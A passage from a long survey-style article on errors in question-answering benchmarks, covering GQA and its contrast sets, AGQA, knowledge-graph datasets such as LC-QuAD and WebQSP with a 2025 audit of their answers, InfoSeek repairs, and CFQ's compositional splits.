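They then trained LXMERT to accept the alternative words. Its score fell to 59.0% under GQA's rule and rose to 65.2% under the more lenient one, so the model lost points under GQA's rule for learning that questions can have more than one right answer.

In a smaller check that gave a similar error rate, *CHIRP* (Roger, Humane and colleagues, 2025) found that 9 of 100 randomly chosen GQA questions had incorrect gold answers (95% confidence interval 3.4% to 14.6%). The paper concluded that two models within 3 points of each other on GQA may be equally good. That doesn't quite follow, because when the gold answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are both marked wrong. Label errors are a stronger reason to doubt a small gap when one model may have learned to reproduce them.

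Some researchers avoid the matching problem by changing the test. *From Training-Free to Adaptive* (2024) describes a version of GQA that keeps only yes/no questions and questions that offer a choice of answers, 5,677 in all, or about half of the evaluation set. The researchers objected that if a question asks what an airplane is flying above and the expected answer is "ocean", GQA would mark "beach" wrong. Their version removes such disputes, but also the open questions, whose answers were the hardest to guess.

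### Contrast sets

A contrast set consists of test questions that have been changed slightly so that their answers change. A system that answered the original question for the right reason should also answer the new version correctly. People usually write these sets by hand, but Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs*, generated them automatically for GQA.

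The program that alters the questions handles six common templates, which cover about 29,000 questions, or 22% of the validation set. If the question is "Is there a fence near the puddle?" and the answer is "yes", the program replaces "fence" with an object that the scene graph doesn't list, such as "wall", which changes the answer to "no". For questions about position, it can change "left" to "right".

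| | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | 64.9% | 51.5% |
| LXMERT | 83.9% | 67.2% |
| People (553 of each) | 76.6% | 72.3% |

The drop was largest for questions that mention two objects. MAC scored below chance, at 44% and 38%, on the two kinds of altered question about relative position, such as whether a boy is to the right of a man. This can happen if a model often gives the same answer to both versions, since it then gets the altered one wrong whenever it got the original right.

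People's scores also fell, by about 4 points, and Bitton and colleagues traced most of that drop to mismatches between the picture and the scene graph. A new "no" answer can be wrong if the scene graph leaves out an object that is in the picture. If labeling errors lowered the models' scores about as much as people's, then without those errors MAC would have dropped about 9 points and LXMERT about 12, which is still substantial.

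LXMERT scored 7 points higher than people on the original questions. It may have learned patterns in the answer key, or been trained on some of this material. MAC scored 11 points higher on these questions than on GQA's test set in 2019, which suggests that they were easier than average, but LXMERT scored 24 points higher on them than on the evaluation set that Luo and colleagues used.

Training on 80,000 altered questions raised MAC's score on the contrast set to 68.4% and LXMERT's to 77.2%, and lowered their scores on the original questions by about 1 point or less. The models could therefore learn much of what the contrast set required, but they hadn't learned it from GQA's 943,000 balanced training questions.

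Bitton and colleagues also found that LXMERT answered an original question and all its altered versions correctly 63.4% of the time with one altered version and 46.1% with up to five. Some decline is inevitable because each extra question is another chance for the model to make a mistake or for the label to be wrong.

### AGQA and questions about videos

Missing annotations cause more trouble in videos, where things change from moment to moment. *AGQA* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2021) extends GQA's method to 9,600 home videos, using existing scene graphs for selected frames and lists of actions with start and end times. Its method generated 192 million questions, such as "What did they tidy after snuggling with a blanket?", which the researchers cut to a balanced set of 3.9 million.

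The video annotators labelled objects only if they mattered to a listed action. Someone who briefly brushes against a table may have no "touching" label, in which case the benchmark's answer to "Did they touch a table?" will be "no". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues filled some gaps with rules, such as the rule that anyone holding an object is also touching it. Other gaps had no safe rule; for example, people watching a phone are usually touching it, but not always.

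Online workers who watched the videos judged 86.0% of the gold answers correct. The AGQA paper compares this with human accuracy on GQA and CLEVR, but in those studies people had to answer the questions themselves. AGQA's closest equivalent was a task in which workers chose an answer from a list, and they matched the answer key only 71.6% of the time. Checking a suggested answer is easier than finding one, and it can also be too lenient. When the researchers deliberately included wrong answers, workers rejected only 80% of them.

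The best model scored 47.7%. A model called HCRN scored 47.4% with the video and 47.0% without it, so nearly all its success came from the wording of the questions. For example, a person who is about to open a refrigerator is probably in a kitchen, and so is more likely to be holding a dish.

*AGQA 2.0* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2022) removed most of this clue from the two-answer questions. The earlier version balanced all questions about holding a dish as one group, while the new one balances those about holding a dish before opening the refrigerator as a separate group. On questions about whether something happened, the blind model's accuracy fell from 72.1% to 50.1%, which is no better than guessing. The same model with the video fell from 72.2% to 50.0%, so its earlier success on these questions apparently did not come from the video.

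The revision also repaired some ambiguous templates. Someone watching television isn't touching it, so the questions now ask about "interacting with" objects instead of "contacting" them. The researchers removed questions about interacting with doorways because they couldn't say what would count as an interaction. These changes should have made the answers more accurate, but the researchers didn't report a new human check, and rewording doesn't fix answers that are wrong because an annotation is missing.

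### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use GQA mainly to compare small models or parts of models. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) uses it to compare methods of turning images into data for a language model. *OccamToken* (2026) uses it to see what a model loses when it discards some of that data to save computing. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of much larger models, uses other benchmarks for general questions about images. The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* places GQA in an earlier generation of tests, whose public, unchanging questions may have entered models' training data.

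Recent model scores are well below the 89.3% people scored in 2019. Wizwand's *Compositional Question Answering on GQA (Exact)*, a web page that collects published results, lists 73% for LLaVA-Next-8B and 71.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in January 2026. Another Wizwand collection, *Visual Reasoning on GQA (test)*, has a top score of 69% for early 2026, with most entries between 52% and 65%.

These scores depend heavily on the test conditions. Wizwand lists 69.4% for the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B under exact matching. *DRScaffold* (2026) reports 58.8% for the same model, even though a language model judged the answers by their meaning, which ought to be more lenient. Wizwand also lists a lower score (63%) for the newer and slightly larger Qwen3-VL-4B than for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Differences in prompts, answer format or choice of questions could easily affect the scores more than differences in the models'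 visual ability.

The remaining errors probably come from both the models and the labels. By the rough estimate above, a model with perfect sight would still lose 12 to 20 points on GQA, while a model that scores 72% loses 28. Label and matching problems could therefore explain about half of that model's errors or more, though it would have answered some of those questions wrongly anyway. On ST-VQA, a different benchmark with short answers about images, *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that 28% to 48% of the models' answers marked wrong were acceptable.

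Weaker models still make many real mistakes on GQA. The training method in *DRScaffold* raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 58.8% to 65.5% without any training on GQA, so the gain is unlikely to have come from learning GQA's answer key. Scores would be harder to interpret for the strongest current models. A score well above 90% would suggest that the model had learned the answer key's errors as well as its correct answers.

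## Benchmarks generated from knowledge graphs and their error rates

A knowledge graph is similar to GQA's scene graphs, but it describes the world at large rather than a single photograph. It stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Germany, capital, Berlin". The best-known public knowledge graphs are DBpedia, which comes from Wikipedia's pages; Wikidata, which volunteers edit; and Freebase, which has not been maintained since 2016.

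Benchmark builders can use a knowledge graph as a huge, ready-made set of source annotations. It also comes with a query language, usually SPARQL, so a question's logical form is a query that a computer can run. But the answers can only be as good as the graph. In 2025, researchers checked samples from 16 knowledge-graph datasets and judged little more than half of the answers correct.

### From query to question in LC-QuAD

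Benchmark builders used to collect questions first and then have experts write a query for each one. LC-QuAD, a set of 5,000 questions that Trivedi, Maheshwari, Dubey and Lehmann published in 2017, starts with the queries and turns them into questions. Maheshwari, Dubey and colleagues explain in *How to Revert Question Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (2017) that this direction is easier because a query names exactly the things and relations it concerns. Small mistakes also do less harm in English, because a reader can understand a clumsy sentence but a computer can't run a faulty query.

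In their slides for *LC-QuAD*, Trivedi, Maheshwari and colleagues (2017) follow one question through the process:

1. They chose an answer to start from, the novelist Stephen King.
2. A program collected the facts in DBpedia within two steps of King, and dropped those with unsuitable relations.
3. It fitted these facts to a query template, here `x {relation 1} {thing 1}, x {relation 2} {thing 2}`. This means "find every x for which both facts hold".
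4. Filling the slots gave the query `x influencedBy J.R.R. Tolkien, x award Hugo Award`.
5. A matching question template produced "Whose influenced by is J. R. R. Tolkien, and award is the Hugo Award."
6. A person rewrote this as "Name someone influenced by J. R. R. Tolkien, who won the Hugo Award?"
7. Another person reviewed the result.

The program used a list of 615 approved relations, which excluded facts about things like file names and thumbnail pictures. Three of the researchers rewrote the stilted questions themselves, which took about 48 seconds per question, and the review took another 20. Writing a question straight from the query, without a stilted version to start from, took them about 94 seconds.

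emrQA filled the same templates thousands of times, but LC-QuAD avoids this. If the program had already asked for the capital of Germany, it wouldn't ask for the capital of France, since someone would have to rewrite both questions and the extra one would add little variety.

### Where grammar and meaning get lost

The stilted questions are often ungrammatical because a relation's name can be almost any part of speech. "President" is a noun, "bought" is a verb and "born in" is a phrase, but the template puts them all in the same slot. Some entities also have awkward names, such as "2009 FIFA Club World Cup squads". A fluent speaker can usually fix these questions without knowing anything about databases.

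Changes of meaning are harder to notice. The Tolkien question asks for "someone", but its query returns everyone in DBpedia who fits. A system that gives one correct name answers the question as asked but loses marks if the scoring requires the whole list.

Odd facts in the graph also produce odd questions. In *Spider4SPARQL*, Kosten, Cudré-Mauroux and Stockinger (2023) quote an LC-QuAD test question that asks which architect of a Marine Corps air station "was also tenant of New Sanno hotel". The answer is presumably a part of the armed forces that DBpedia lists as both the station's architect and the hotel's tenant. The grammar is passable, but it's hard to imagine anyone asking this. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledged that their questions reflect what is in DBpedia and don't accurately represent what people ask.

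The hotel question also contains a shortcut. It gives both names exactly as they appear in DBpedia, so a system can find the right entries by matching text, much as systems could on emrQA. Kosten and colleagues contrast it with a question that a person wrote about a different database: "Give the name of the nation that uses the greatest amount of languages". That database has entries for countries, so a system has to work out that "nation" means "country".

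*LC-QuAD 2.0* (Dubey, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to 30,000 questions from 22 query templates. It added two-part questions, such as when and where Barack Obama got married, and yes/no questions about invented facts, so that the answer can be "no". Online workers reworded each stilted question to sound natural, paraphrased the result, and checked whether the versions had the same meaning.

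Some changes of meaning still got through. "What is albedo of Saturn?" became "What is the total solar radiation reflected off of Saturn?", but albedo is the proportion of light that a planet reflects, not the amount. The query still returns the albedo, so a system that answers the new wording correctly will be marked wrong. Dubey and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar in meaning the versions of a question were, and report averages of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 is identical. Averages that high can still include many questions whose meaning changed.

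LC-QuAD 2.0 keeps both the template wording and the human wording, so researchers can test how much the wording matters. In *FRASE*, Diallo and Zouaq (2025) trained five language models to write queries from the template wordings. The best of them, Phi-4, answered 37% of test questions correctly in template wording and 21% in human wording. The other four scored between 5 and 17 percentage points lower on the human wording. Much of the drop is probably because the models learned the templates' phrasing, since they saw no human wordings in training. But questions like the one about Saturn would also lower the score, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

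### ComplexWebQuestions and MetaQA

ComplexWebQuestions starts from questions that people wrote, taken from WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP), which added Freebase queries to questions from Google's search suggestions. *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions* (Talmor and Berant, 2018) describes how a program made these queries harder by adding another condition, asking for the largest or smallest of something, comparing values, or replacing a name with a description. For example, the program can add a phrase about who produced the movie to the question "What movies have robert pattinson starred in?", and an online worker then rewrites the result.

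MetaQA, also from 2018, covers only films. Answering its questions requires one, two or three steps through a graph, such as going from a film to its director and then to the director's other films.

### The 2025 audit

About 30 papers published between 2023 and 2025 used WebQSP or ComplexWebQuestions to test systems that combine language models with knowledge graphs. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked the benchmarks' questions and answers by hand to find out how far such results can be trusted.

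The sample contained 1,180 randomly drawn questions, with 300 from ComplexWebQuestions, 100 from WebQSP and 60 from each of the other benchmarks, counting the two versions of LC-QuAD as one. Two reviewers with experience in the field independently checked whether each answer was factually correct, whether the question was clear, and whether the query, if there was one, matched the question. They settled disagreements by discussion.

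On average, they judged 57% correct. The table groups the results for most of the datasets by whether the builders started with questions from people or queries from a program. It omits three datasets that don't fit neatly into either group.

| Dataset | Builders began with | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBaseQA | Questions | 99% |
| CFQ | Queries | 72% |
| GraphQuestions | Queries | 70% |
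| KQA Pro | Queries | 67% |
| ComplexQuestions | Questions | 63% |
| QALD-9-Plus | Questions | 63% |
| QALD-9 | Questions | 62% |
| WebQSP | Questions | 52% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | Queries (expanded from WebQSP) | 49% |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 | Queries | 38% |
| GrailQA | Queries | 30% |
| MetaQA | Queries | 20% |

### What was wrong with the questions and answers

Some gold answers were wrong from the start. In WebQSP, the gold answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is "2005". A ComplexWebQuestions item asks for the time zone of a place "where the time zone is Central Western". The question contains the answer, but the gold answers are forms of government, such as constitutional monarchy.

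Other answers were once correct but are now outdated. WebQSP names Ollanta Humala as the president of Peru "now", but he left office in 2016. A MetaQA question asks when the films by the director of *Rosemary's Baby* were released, and the years in its answer end before the director's 2023 film. A benchmark builder could prevent this by including a date in the question, but most templates have no slot for one.

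Answers can also be incomplete, because they come from querying a graph that may contain only a small fraction of the correct ones. For example, the only accepted answer to the GrailQA question "What fossil specimen dates from the Eocene?" is *Darwinius masillae*, although the Eocene lasted over 20 million years and left a great many fossils.

Some WebQSP questions are ambiguous or wrongly assume a single answer. In "What does George Wilson do for a living?", the name could refer to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, one in *Dennis the Menace* or any of several athletes. Another question asks for "the book" that Charles Darwin wrote, but its answer key lists 153 entries, only 94 of them distinct.

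Zhang and colleagues also objected to questions that are too easy, such as "What is the area code of Berlin?", even if the answers are accurate. FreeBaseQA has the most accurate answers in the audit, but GPT-4o got 90% of its questions right without using a knowledge graph. This blind baseline suggests that FreeBaseQA mostly tests what a model has memorised.

Exact string matching can mark a correct answer wrong even when the gold answer is good. QALD-9 gives the earth's diameter as "1.2742e+07", so a system that answers "12,742 km" is marked wrong. On KGQAGen-10k, the replacement dataset that Zhang and colleagues built, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 47% to 57% when a language model also accepted answers with the same meaning.

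### How far to trust the audit

The 38% for LC-QuAD comes from a small sample, in which 23 of 60 questions were correct, so the 95% Wilson interval runs from 27% to 51%. The sample also mixes two datasets. Of the 7,046 questions in the combined test sets, 6,046 belong to LC-QuAD 2.0, so a random 60 would include only eight or nine from the original 2017 version, and the 38% is very weak evidence about that version. The figure for ComplexWebQuestions is more precise, with an interval of 44% to 55%.

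The paper reports 20% for MetaQA in its table but 25% in its text, a difference of three questions. Its figure of 98.67% for FreeBaseQA isn't possible with a sample of 60, since 59 correct answers would make 98.33%. The rows of the table average about 56%, not 57%. These errors don't change the overall result, and MetaQA looks very bad at either figure.

More importantly, the paper gives examples of each kind of error without counting them. The audit therefore doesn't show whether outdated answers, which call for a newer graph, are more common than ambiguous questions, which call for better templates. The paper also doesn't say how often the two reviewers initially disagreed. Some of their decisions are debatable, such as faulting FreeBaseQA for accepting "pungency" but not "spiciness" as what Scoville units measure. The researchers were also offering a replacement, which they rated 96% correct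 by the same procedure, so they had some incentive to be strict with the older datasets.

According to Kosten and colleagues, systems had reached 85% accuracy on the original LC-QuAD by 2019. Such accuracy is possible even if a large share of the gold answers are false, because a system that writes the intended query and runs it on the same copy of the graph gets the gold answer whether or not it is true. The copy does have to be the same. The LC-QuAD web page tells users to install DBpedia's April 2016 version because many of the queries may return nothing from the current public version.

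Outdated and incomplete answers do little harm when a benchmark tests whether a system can translate questions into queries. They do much more harm when the same benchmark tests a language model that draws on what it learned in training, because the model can lose marks for correctly naming Peru's current leader. This second use has become common, so the audit's stricter standard seems reasonable.

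### Whether templates are to blame

People wrote the questions in WebQSP, and the audit found only 52% of its sample correct. It found 49% correct for ComplexWebQuestions, which a program built from WebQSP. The 3-point difference is well within chance for samples of this size. Many of the errors in ComplexWebQuestions may come from WebQSP.

In the table, the seven datasets that began with generated queries average 49% correct. The four that began with human questions average 60%, excluding the trivia dataset FreeBaseQA. But the generated datasets range from 20% to 72%, and three of them scored higher than all four of the human ones. CFQ and MetaQA were both generated by programs, so that can't explain the difference between them.

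Reading tests with questions written by people offer another comparison. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several leading language models 250 questions from each of SQuAD2.0, HotpotQA and DROP, which ask about passages of text. They then inspected every question that at least one model answered differently from the answer key. From lowest to highest, the three sets had 47 (19%), 72 (29%) and 90 (36%) flawed questions. These are minimums, because the method misses any flawed question on which all the models agree with the answer key.

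Many of the flaws came from open-ended questions with more acceptable answers than anyone could list. Others came from people writing questions by hand in a template-like way. SQuAD2.0 includes questions whose answers aren't in the passage, and one worker apparently wrote one by changing "is" to "isn't", which produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

Human-written benchmarks also contain many errors, though apparently fewer than the knowledge-graph datasets. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two studies used different definitions and methods. Part of the gap probably comes from the type of test rather than from who wrote the questions, since a reading test supplies the passage that contains the answer, and that passage doesn't go out of date.

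### InfoSeek

InfoSeek has over 1.3 million questions about things in photographs, such as how high above sea level a memorial park is. A program made the questions and answers from Wikidata, but researchers test systems by letting them search a different source, Wikipedia articles.

Ma, Rayeed and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2025 audit, audited InfoSeek in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (July 2026). They had a language model check each gold answer against the Wikipedia article on the question's subject, and it found no support for the answer in 22% of cases. For example, the gold answer for the elevation of the Wright Brothers National Memorial is "10 foot", but the article doesn't mention elevation. Sometimes the sources differ slightly, as with a McLaren car whose mass is 1,302 kg in Wikidata and 1,301 kg in Wikipedia.

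The researchers also judged 47% of the questions ambiguous. "How big can this plant become?" could refer to height or width, and the expected answer to a question about where an animal lives could be a country or a continent.

They did the same for E-VQA, which also uses templates but takes its answers from the Wikipedia articles themselves. 59% of its questions were ambiguous, but only about 1% of its answers lacked support. This comparison separates the causes better than the 2025 audit could. The templates seem to cause much of the ambiguity, while the unsupported answers come from mixing two sources.

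InfoSeek's photographs also tend to show one main object, so a system can find the right article by comparing whole pictures. When Ma and colleagues placed a second picture of the same kind of object beside the original and added a phrase such as "on the left" to the question, the share of searches that ranked the right article first fell from 43.1% to 14.7%. Using an empty panel instead of the second picture lowered the share from 43.1% to 26.2%, so more than half of the fall came from the unfamiliar layout.

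### What repairs did to the rankings

Ma and colleagues then repaired both benchmarks. They removed an InfoSeek question only if two language models both labeled its answer as unsupported by the article, which left 58,285 of 71,335 questions. They corrected answers that conflicted with the article and added missing details to vague questions. When two people answered 200 of the repaired questions from the articles, they matched the gold answers 91.5% of the time.

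The researchers tested each system on both the original and repaired versions of 1,924 questions from InfoSeek and 4,750 from E-VQA. All the systems in the table except the last are designed to search for articles.

| System | InfoSeek, original | InfoSeek, repaired | E-VQA, original | E-VQA, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-PRF | 44.9 | 43.6 | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| ReflectiVA | 37.3 | 38.1 | 36.8 | 36.6 |
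| IBA | 34.5 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 42.7 |
| EchoSight | 30.9 | 37.2 | 40.4 | 40.9 |
| CoMeM | 24.3 | 23.5 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 21.4 | 28.3 | 21.9 | 21.9 |

On InfoSeek, IBA overtook ReflectiVA, and Wiki-PRF's lead over IBA shrank from 10.4 points to 1.2, which is small enough to be chance. Qwen2.5-VL overtook CoMeM. Someone choosing a design from the original scores might have concluded that IBA's approach, which identifies the object and then selects the best section of text, was clearly inferior.

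IBA, the researchers' own system, gained the most, which is a reason for caution, though EchoSight and Qwen2.5-VL, which other groups built, gained nearly as much. A more serious concern is that the repairs may have made the questions easier as well as clearer. For example, changing "When is the mating period of this bird?" to ask for a season reveals what kind of answer is expected. On questions where EchoSight had already found a section of the right article, rewording only the question raised its accuracy from 60.1% to 75.1%. Correcting only the answer made almost no difference, but that group had just 70 questions.

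On E-VQA, the repairs changed almost half of the questions, but no score moved by more than 1.2 points and the ranking stayed the same. E-VQA scores answers by meaning instead of exact wording, which may have already reduced the ambiguity's effect on scores. Errors in a benchmark don't always change its rankings, so their effect has to be measured case by case. Zhang and colleagues didn't repair the older datasets and retest systems on them, so their audit can't show whether the rankings on LC-QuAD or ComplexWebQuestions would change if the errors were fixed.

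## How CFQ separates training from test questions by logical form

emrQA's paraphrase split tests new wordings of familiar logical forms. Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) is stricter. It keeps the parts of the questions the same in training and test and changes how they combine. Someone who understands "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" should also understand "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which has no new words or grammar. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation.

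*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced CFQ, a benchmark of 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people and companies behind them.

### Small rules in place of templates

CFQ has no fixed list of templates. A program assembles each question and its query from a stock of 443 rules. For "Did Agustin Almodovar executive produce Deadfall", it works roughly like this:

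1. Grammar rules build the sentence "Did M0 executive produce M1", in which M0 and M1 are slots, together with an internal logical form.
2. Inference rules make any changes to that logical form that don't depend on the wording.
3. Resolution rules translate it into a SPARQL query. A knowledge rule supplies the name of the Freebase relation for "executive produce".
4. The program runs the query on Freebase to find names that fit the slots, and drops the question if there are none. For a yes/no question, it also makes a "no" version by mixing in names from another match, then keeps one version at random.

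The last step produces 65,092 "yes" answers and 65,479 "no" answers, so always guessing the same answer would be right only about half the time. But the main task is to write the query, not answer the question. Systems see "M0" and "M1" in place of names, so they do not need to recognise names.

CFQ fills each sentence pattern only once. Its queries still have 34,921 different patterns after names and relations are removed, compared with 2,474 in ComplexWebQuestions.

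### Atoms, compounds and divergence

An atom is a single rule. A compound is a combination of rules that the program applied together, such as the rules for joining two verbs with "and" inside a "Did" question. The program records every rule it uses, so the researchers could count atoms and compounds exactly. Because some rules concern grammar, the split depends on sentence structure as well as on the query.

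Suppose a tiny version of CFQ has two verbs and two question patterns, which make four compounds:

| Compound | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed {film}? | 45% | 5% |
| Did {person} produce {film}? | 45% | 5% |
| Who produced {film}? | 5% | 45% |
| Did {person} direct {film}? | 5% | 45% |

To compare the two columns, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient, a measure of how much two distributions overlap:

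```
C = Σ p_k^α × q_k^(1−α), summed over every item k
divergence = 1 − C
```

Here p_k is an item's share of the training set and q_k is its share of the test set. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they share no items. For atoms, α is 0.5, which weights the two sets equally. For compounds, α is 0.1, so whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often.

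In the table, each verb and each question pattern makes up half of both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. For the compounds:

```
C = 2 × (0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9) + 2 × (0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9)
  = 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847
```

The compound divergence is only about 0.15, even though the compounds that are common in training are rare in the test. Removing the last two compounds from training and giving the first two 50% each raises the divergence to 0.87, although the atoms still match perfectly. With α at 0.5, it would have risen only from 0.40 to 0.68.

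A CFQ question contains many overlapping compounds, so the researchers weight them to avoid counting nearly the same combination twice. A program starts with empty training and test sets and adds questions to each in turn, choosing those that bring the two divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes a question to avoid getting stuck. Some of its choices are random, so different runs can produce different splits.

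The researchers made three splits with the highest compound divergence they could reach while holding atom divergence to 0.02. They called these maximum compound divergence splits, or MCD1, MCD2 and MCD3. Each has about 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions, and a compound divergence of about 0.7. Just ensuring that no query pattern appears in both sets gives a compound divergence of 0.008, because a query can be new as a whole while nearly all of its smaller combinations appear in training.

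### From 98% to below 20%

Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network from scratch on each split. They counted a query as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one. *Layer-wise Representation Fusion for Compositional Generalization* (2023) lists the scores for each MCD split.

| Model | Random split | MCD average | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 28.9% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
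| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 34.9% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 37.4% | 8.1% | 11.3% |

The most common mistake was leaving out part of the query. All three models failed on "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?" In the faulty query that the paper prints, the director directs both films but edits only M0. The training set had 1,432 "Did" questions that joined two verbs with "and", and 909 that joined two objects, but none that did both.

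Accuracy on the MCD splits levelled off at around 80,000 training questions, so more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped much. On the random split, the models stayed above 95% accuracy even with a tenth of the training data.

CFQ uses each sentence pattern only once, so even in the random split, no test question is a training question with different names. This is demanding by the standards of earlier benchmarks. But when relations are removed as well as names, 71% of the question patterns in the test set also appear in training, as do 73% of the query patterns. On the MCD splits, the figures are at most 3% and 8%. Near-perfect accuracy on the random split therefore shows that a model has learned the kinds of question the generator usually makes, but it is little evidence of how the model will handle a new combination.

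### Other reasons for the low scores

The drop is large, but it may not be entirely a failure to combine known parts. Keysers and colleagues found that compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy across their splits, and concluded that it seemed to capture the core difficulty. Yet the Transformer scored 34.9% on MCD1 and 10.6% on MCD3, even though their compound divergences are nearly the same (0.694 and 0.704), so something other than compound divergence must make MCD3 much harder.

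The query language is one possible cause. *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (2021) raises the possibility that CFQ scores reflect the difficulty of producing SPARQL as well as the difficulty of new combinations. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) includes results from earlier work that support this. T5-3B, a language model pretrained on general text, averaged 49.5% on the MCD splits when it wrote ordinary queries and 83.9% when it wrote them in an intermediate notation. The questions and splits were the same, so the output format caused much of T5's difficulty.

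Another possible explanation is a lack of variety in the training data. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, studied this on COGS, a generated benchmark for turning sentences into logical forms. In its training set, phrases like "a cat on a mat" occur only as the object of a sentence, and the test uses them as the subject. A small Transformer got 1.7% of these right. Adding other kinds of noun phrase to the training set, such as plurals and phrases with adjectives or relative clauses, raised this to 69.3%. With more verb tenses and two invented constructions, it reached 92.4%. Phrases like "a cat on a mat" still never appeared as subjects in training, and adding more sentences of the old kinds made no difference.

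Moisio and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with compound divergence on variants of SCAN, a simpler benchmark, which is the opposite of the CFQ result. This can happen because extra variety in training counts as a difference from the test set. In the example above, if half of the training questions used other verbs, the compound divergence would rise from 0.15 to 0.21, although the training set would still contain all four tested combinations. The measure therefore works best for comparing splits of one dataset, as Keysers and colleagues used it, and is a poor general scale of difficulty.

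### How later systems reached 95%

Early attempts to fix the problem with special designs did badly. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) tested two architectures that researchers had proposed for improving compositional generalisation and found no significant improvement over general-purpose ones. Their MCD averages were 7.1% and 2.8%. Later work did much better, as the figures in Drozdov and colleagues' paper show:

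| System | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | 65.0% | 41.0% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| HPD (specialised design) | 79.6% | 59.6% | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| T5-3B with intermediate notation | 88.4% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| LeAR (specialised design) | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Codex with prompting | 94.3% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.0% |

The last row shows the method of Drozdov and colleagues, who used OpenAI's Codex, a language model tuned on program code, without further training. They used a series of prompts to make Codex divide each question into clauses and phrases. A program then chose 4 to 35 worked examples that covered those parts from a pool of 1,000 training questions. Codex first translated a simple version of the question, such as "What was directed by M3", and then increasingly complete versions up to the full question, with its earlier answers included in the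 prompt.

### Composition or earlier exposure

The MCD splits control which combinations appear in CFQ's training set, but not what a model's pretraining data contains. Codex's training on code probably included SPARQL, and ordinary English has many sentences about people who directed and edited two films. CFQ was also public before the experiment.

Drozdov and colleagues considered whether Codex had been trained on the test questions. They thought its success came from the examples in the prompt, because simpler prompting did worse, which would be odd if the model had memorised the answers. On 500 questions from MCD1, plain examples gave 80.8%, asking for intermediate steps gave 87.2%, and the full method gave 94.4%. They had also replaced Freebase's long relation names with readable ones, so a query memorised word for word would not have matched.

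This is good evidence against memorised answers, but it doesn't rule out the broader kind of exposure. With plain examples, Codex scored 46 points higher than the Transformer that had trained on all of MCD1's training questions. The special prompting added about 14 more. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from what Codex had learned beforehand, perhaps helped by the readable names. The prompts also showed Codex how to break a sentence into parts, so people supplied some of the procedure the benchmark was meant to test.

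The choice of prompt mattered even more on SCAN. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that the same Codex model scored 16.7% on one split with a standard prompt and close to 100% with better methods. The paper notes that this dependence on the prompt can be taken as a sign that the ability is fragile.

Pretraining can also help in ways that seem to depend less on memorization. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on program code, did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. Both benchmarks are in English, so these models can't have gained much from reading similar sentences. Some general familiarity with structured language seems to carry over, whereas pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the results worse.

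Newer studies suggest that unfamiliar combinations remained difficult for language models into 2025. In *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models in Natural-to-Formal Language Conversion* (2025), every model tested did worse as more of the questions required combinations missing from the examples in the prompt. *CompoST* (2025) describes a test with generated questions increasingly far from the training data. In one kind of experiment, the best F1 score was 0.45 on the easy set and 0.09 on the hard one. Even when the input contained all the information needed, scores ranged only from 0.30 to 0.57. Stronger models have come out since, and these tests differ too much from CFQ to compare their results directly with the 95%.

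A high MCD score is strong evidence that a model trained only on CFQ can recombine what it has learned. If a pretrained model gets the same score, it can handle these questions, but the split doesn't show how it learned to. Researchers still use the splits; for example, *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compares two training methods on all three MCD splits.

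### Questions that nobody asks

An obvious objection to CFQ is that its questions are grammatical but very strange. One is "Who was [Lost Boys: The Thirst]'s prequel's sequel's art director?", although a film's prequel's sequel is normally the film itself. Another is whether the poet Wallace Stevens influenced somebody's "spouse and parent". This question passed the check against Freebase because Freebase wrongly lists 502 people or characters as both the spouse and the parent of others. Keysers and colleagues looked at 50 random questions and called three debatable, including the one about Stevens but not the one about the prequel.

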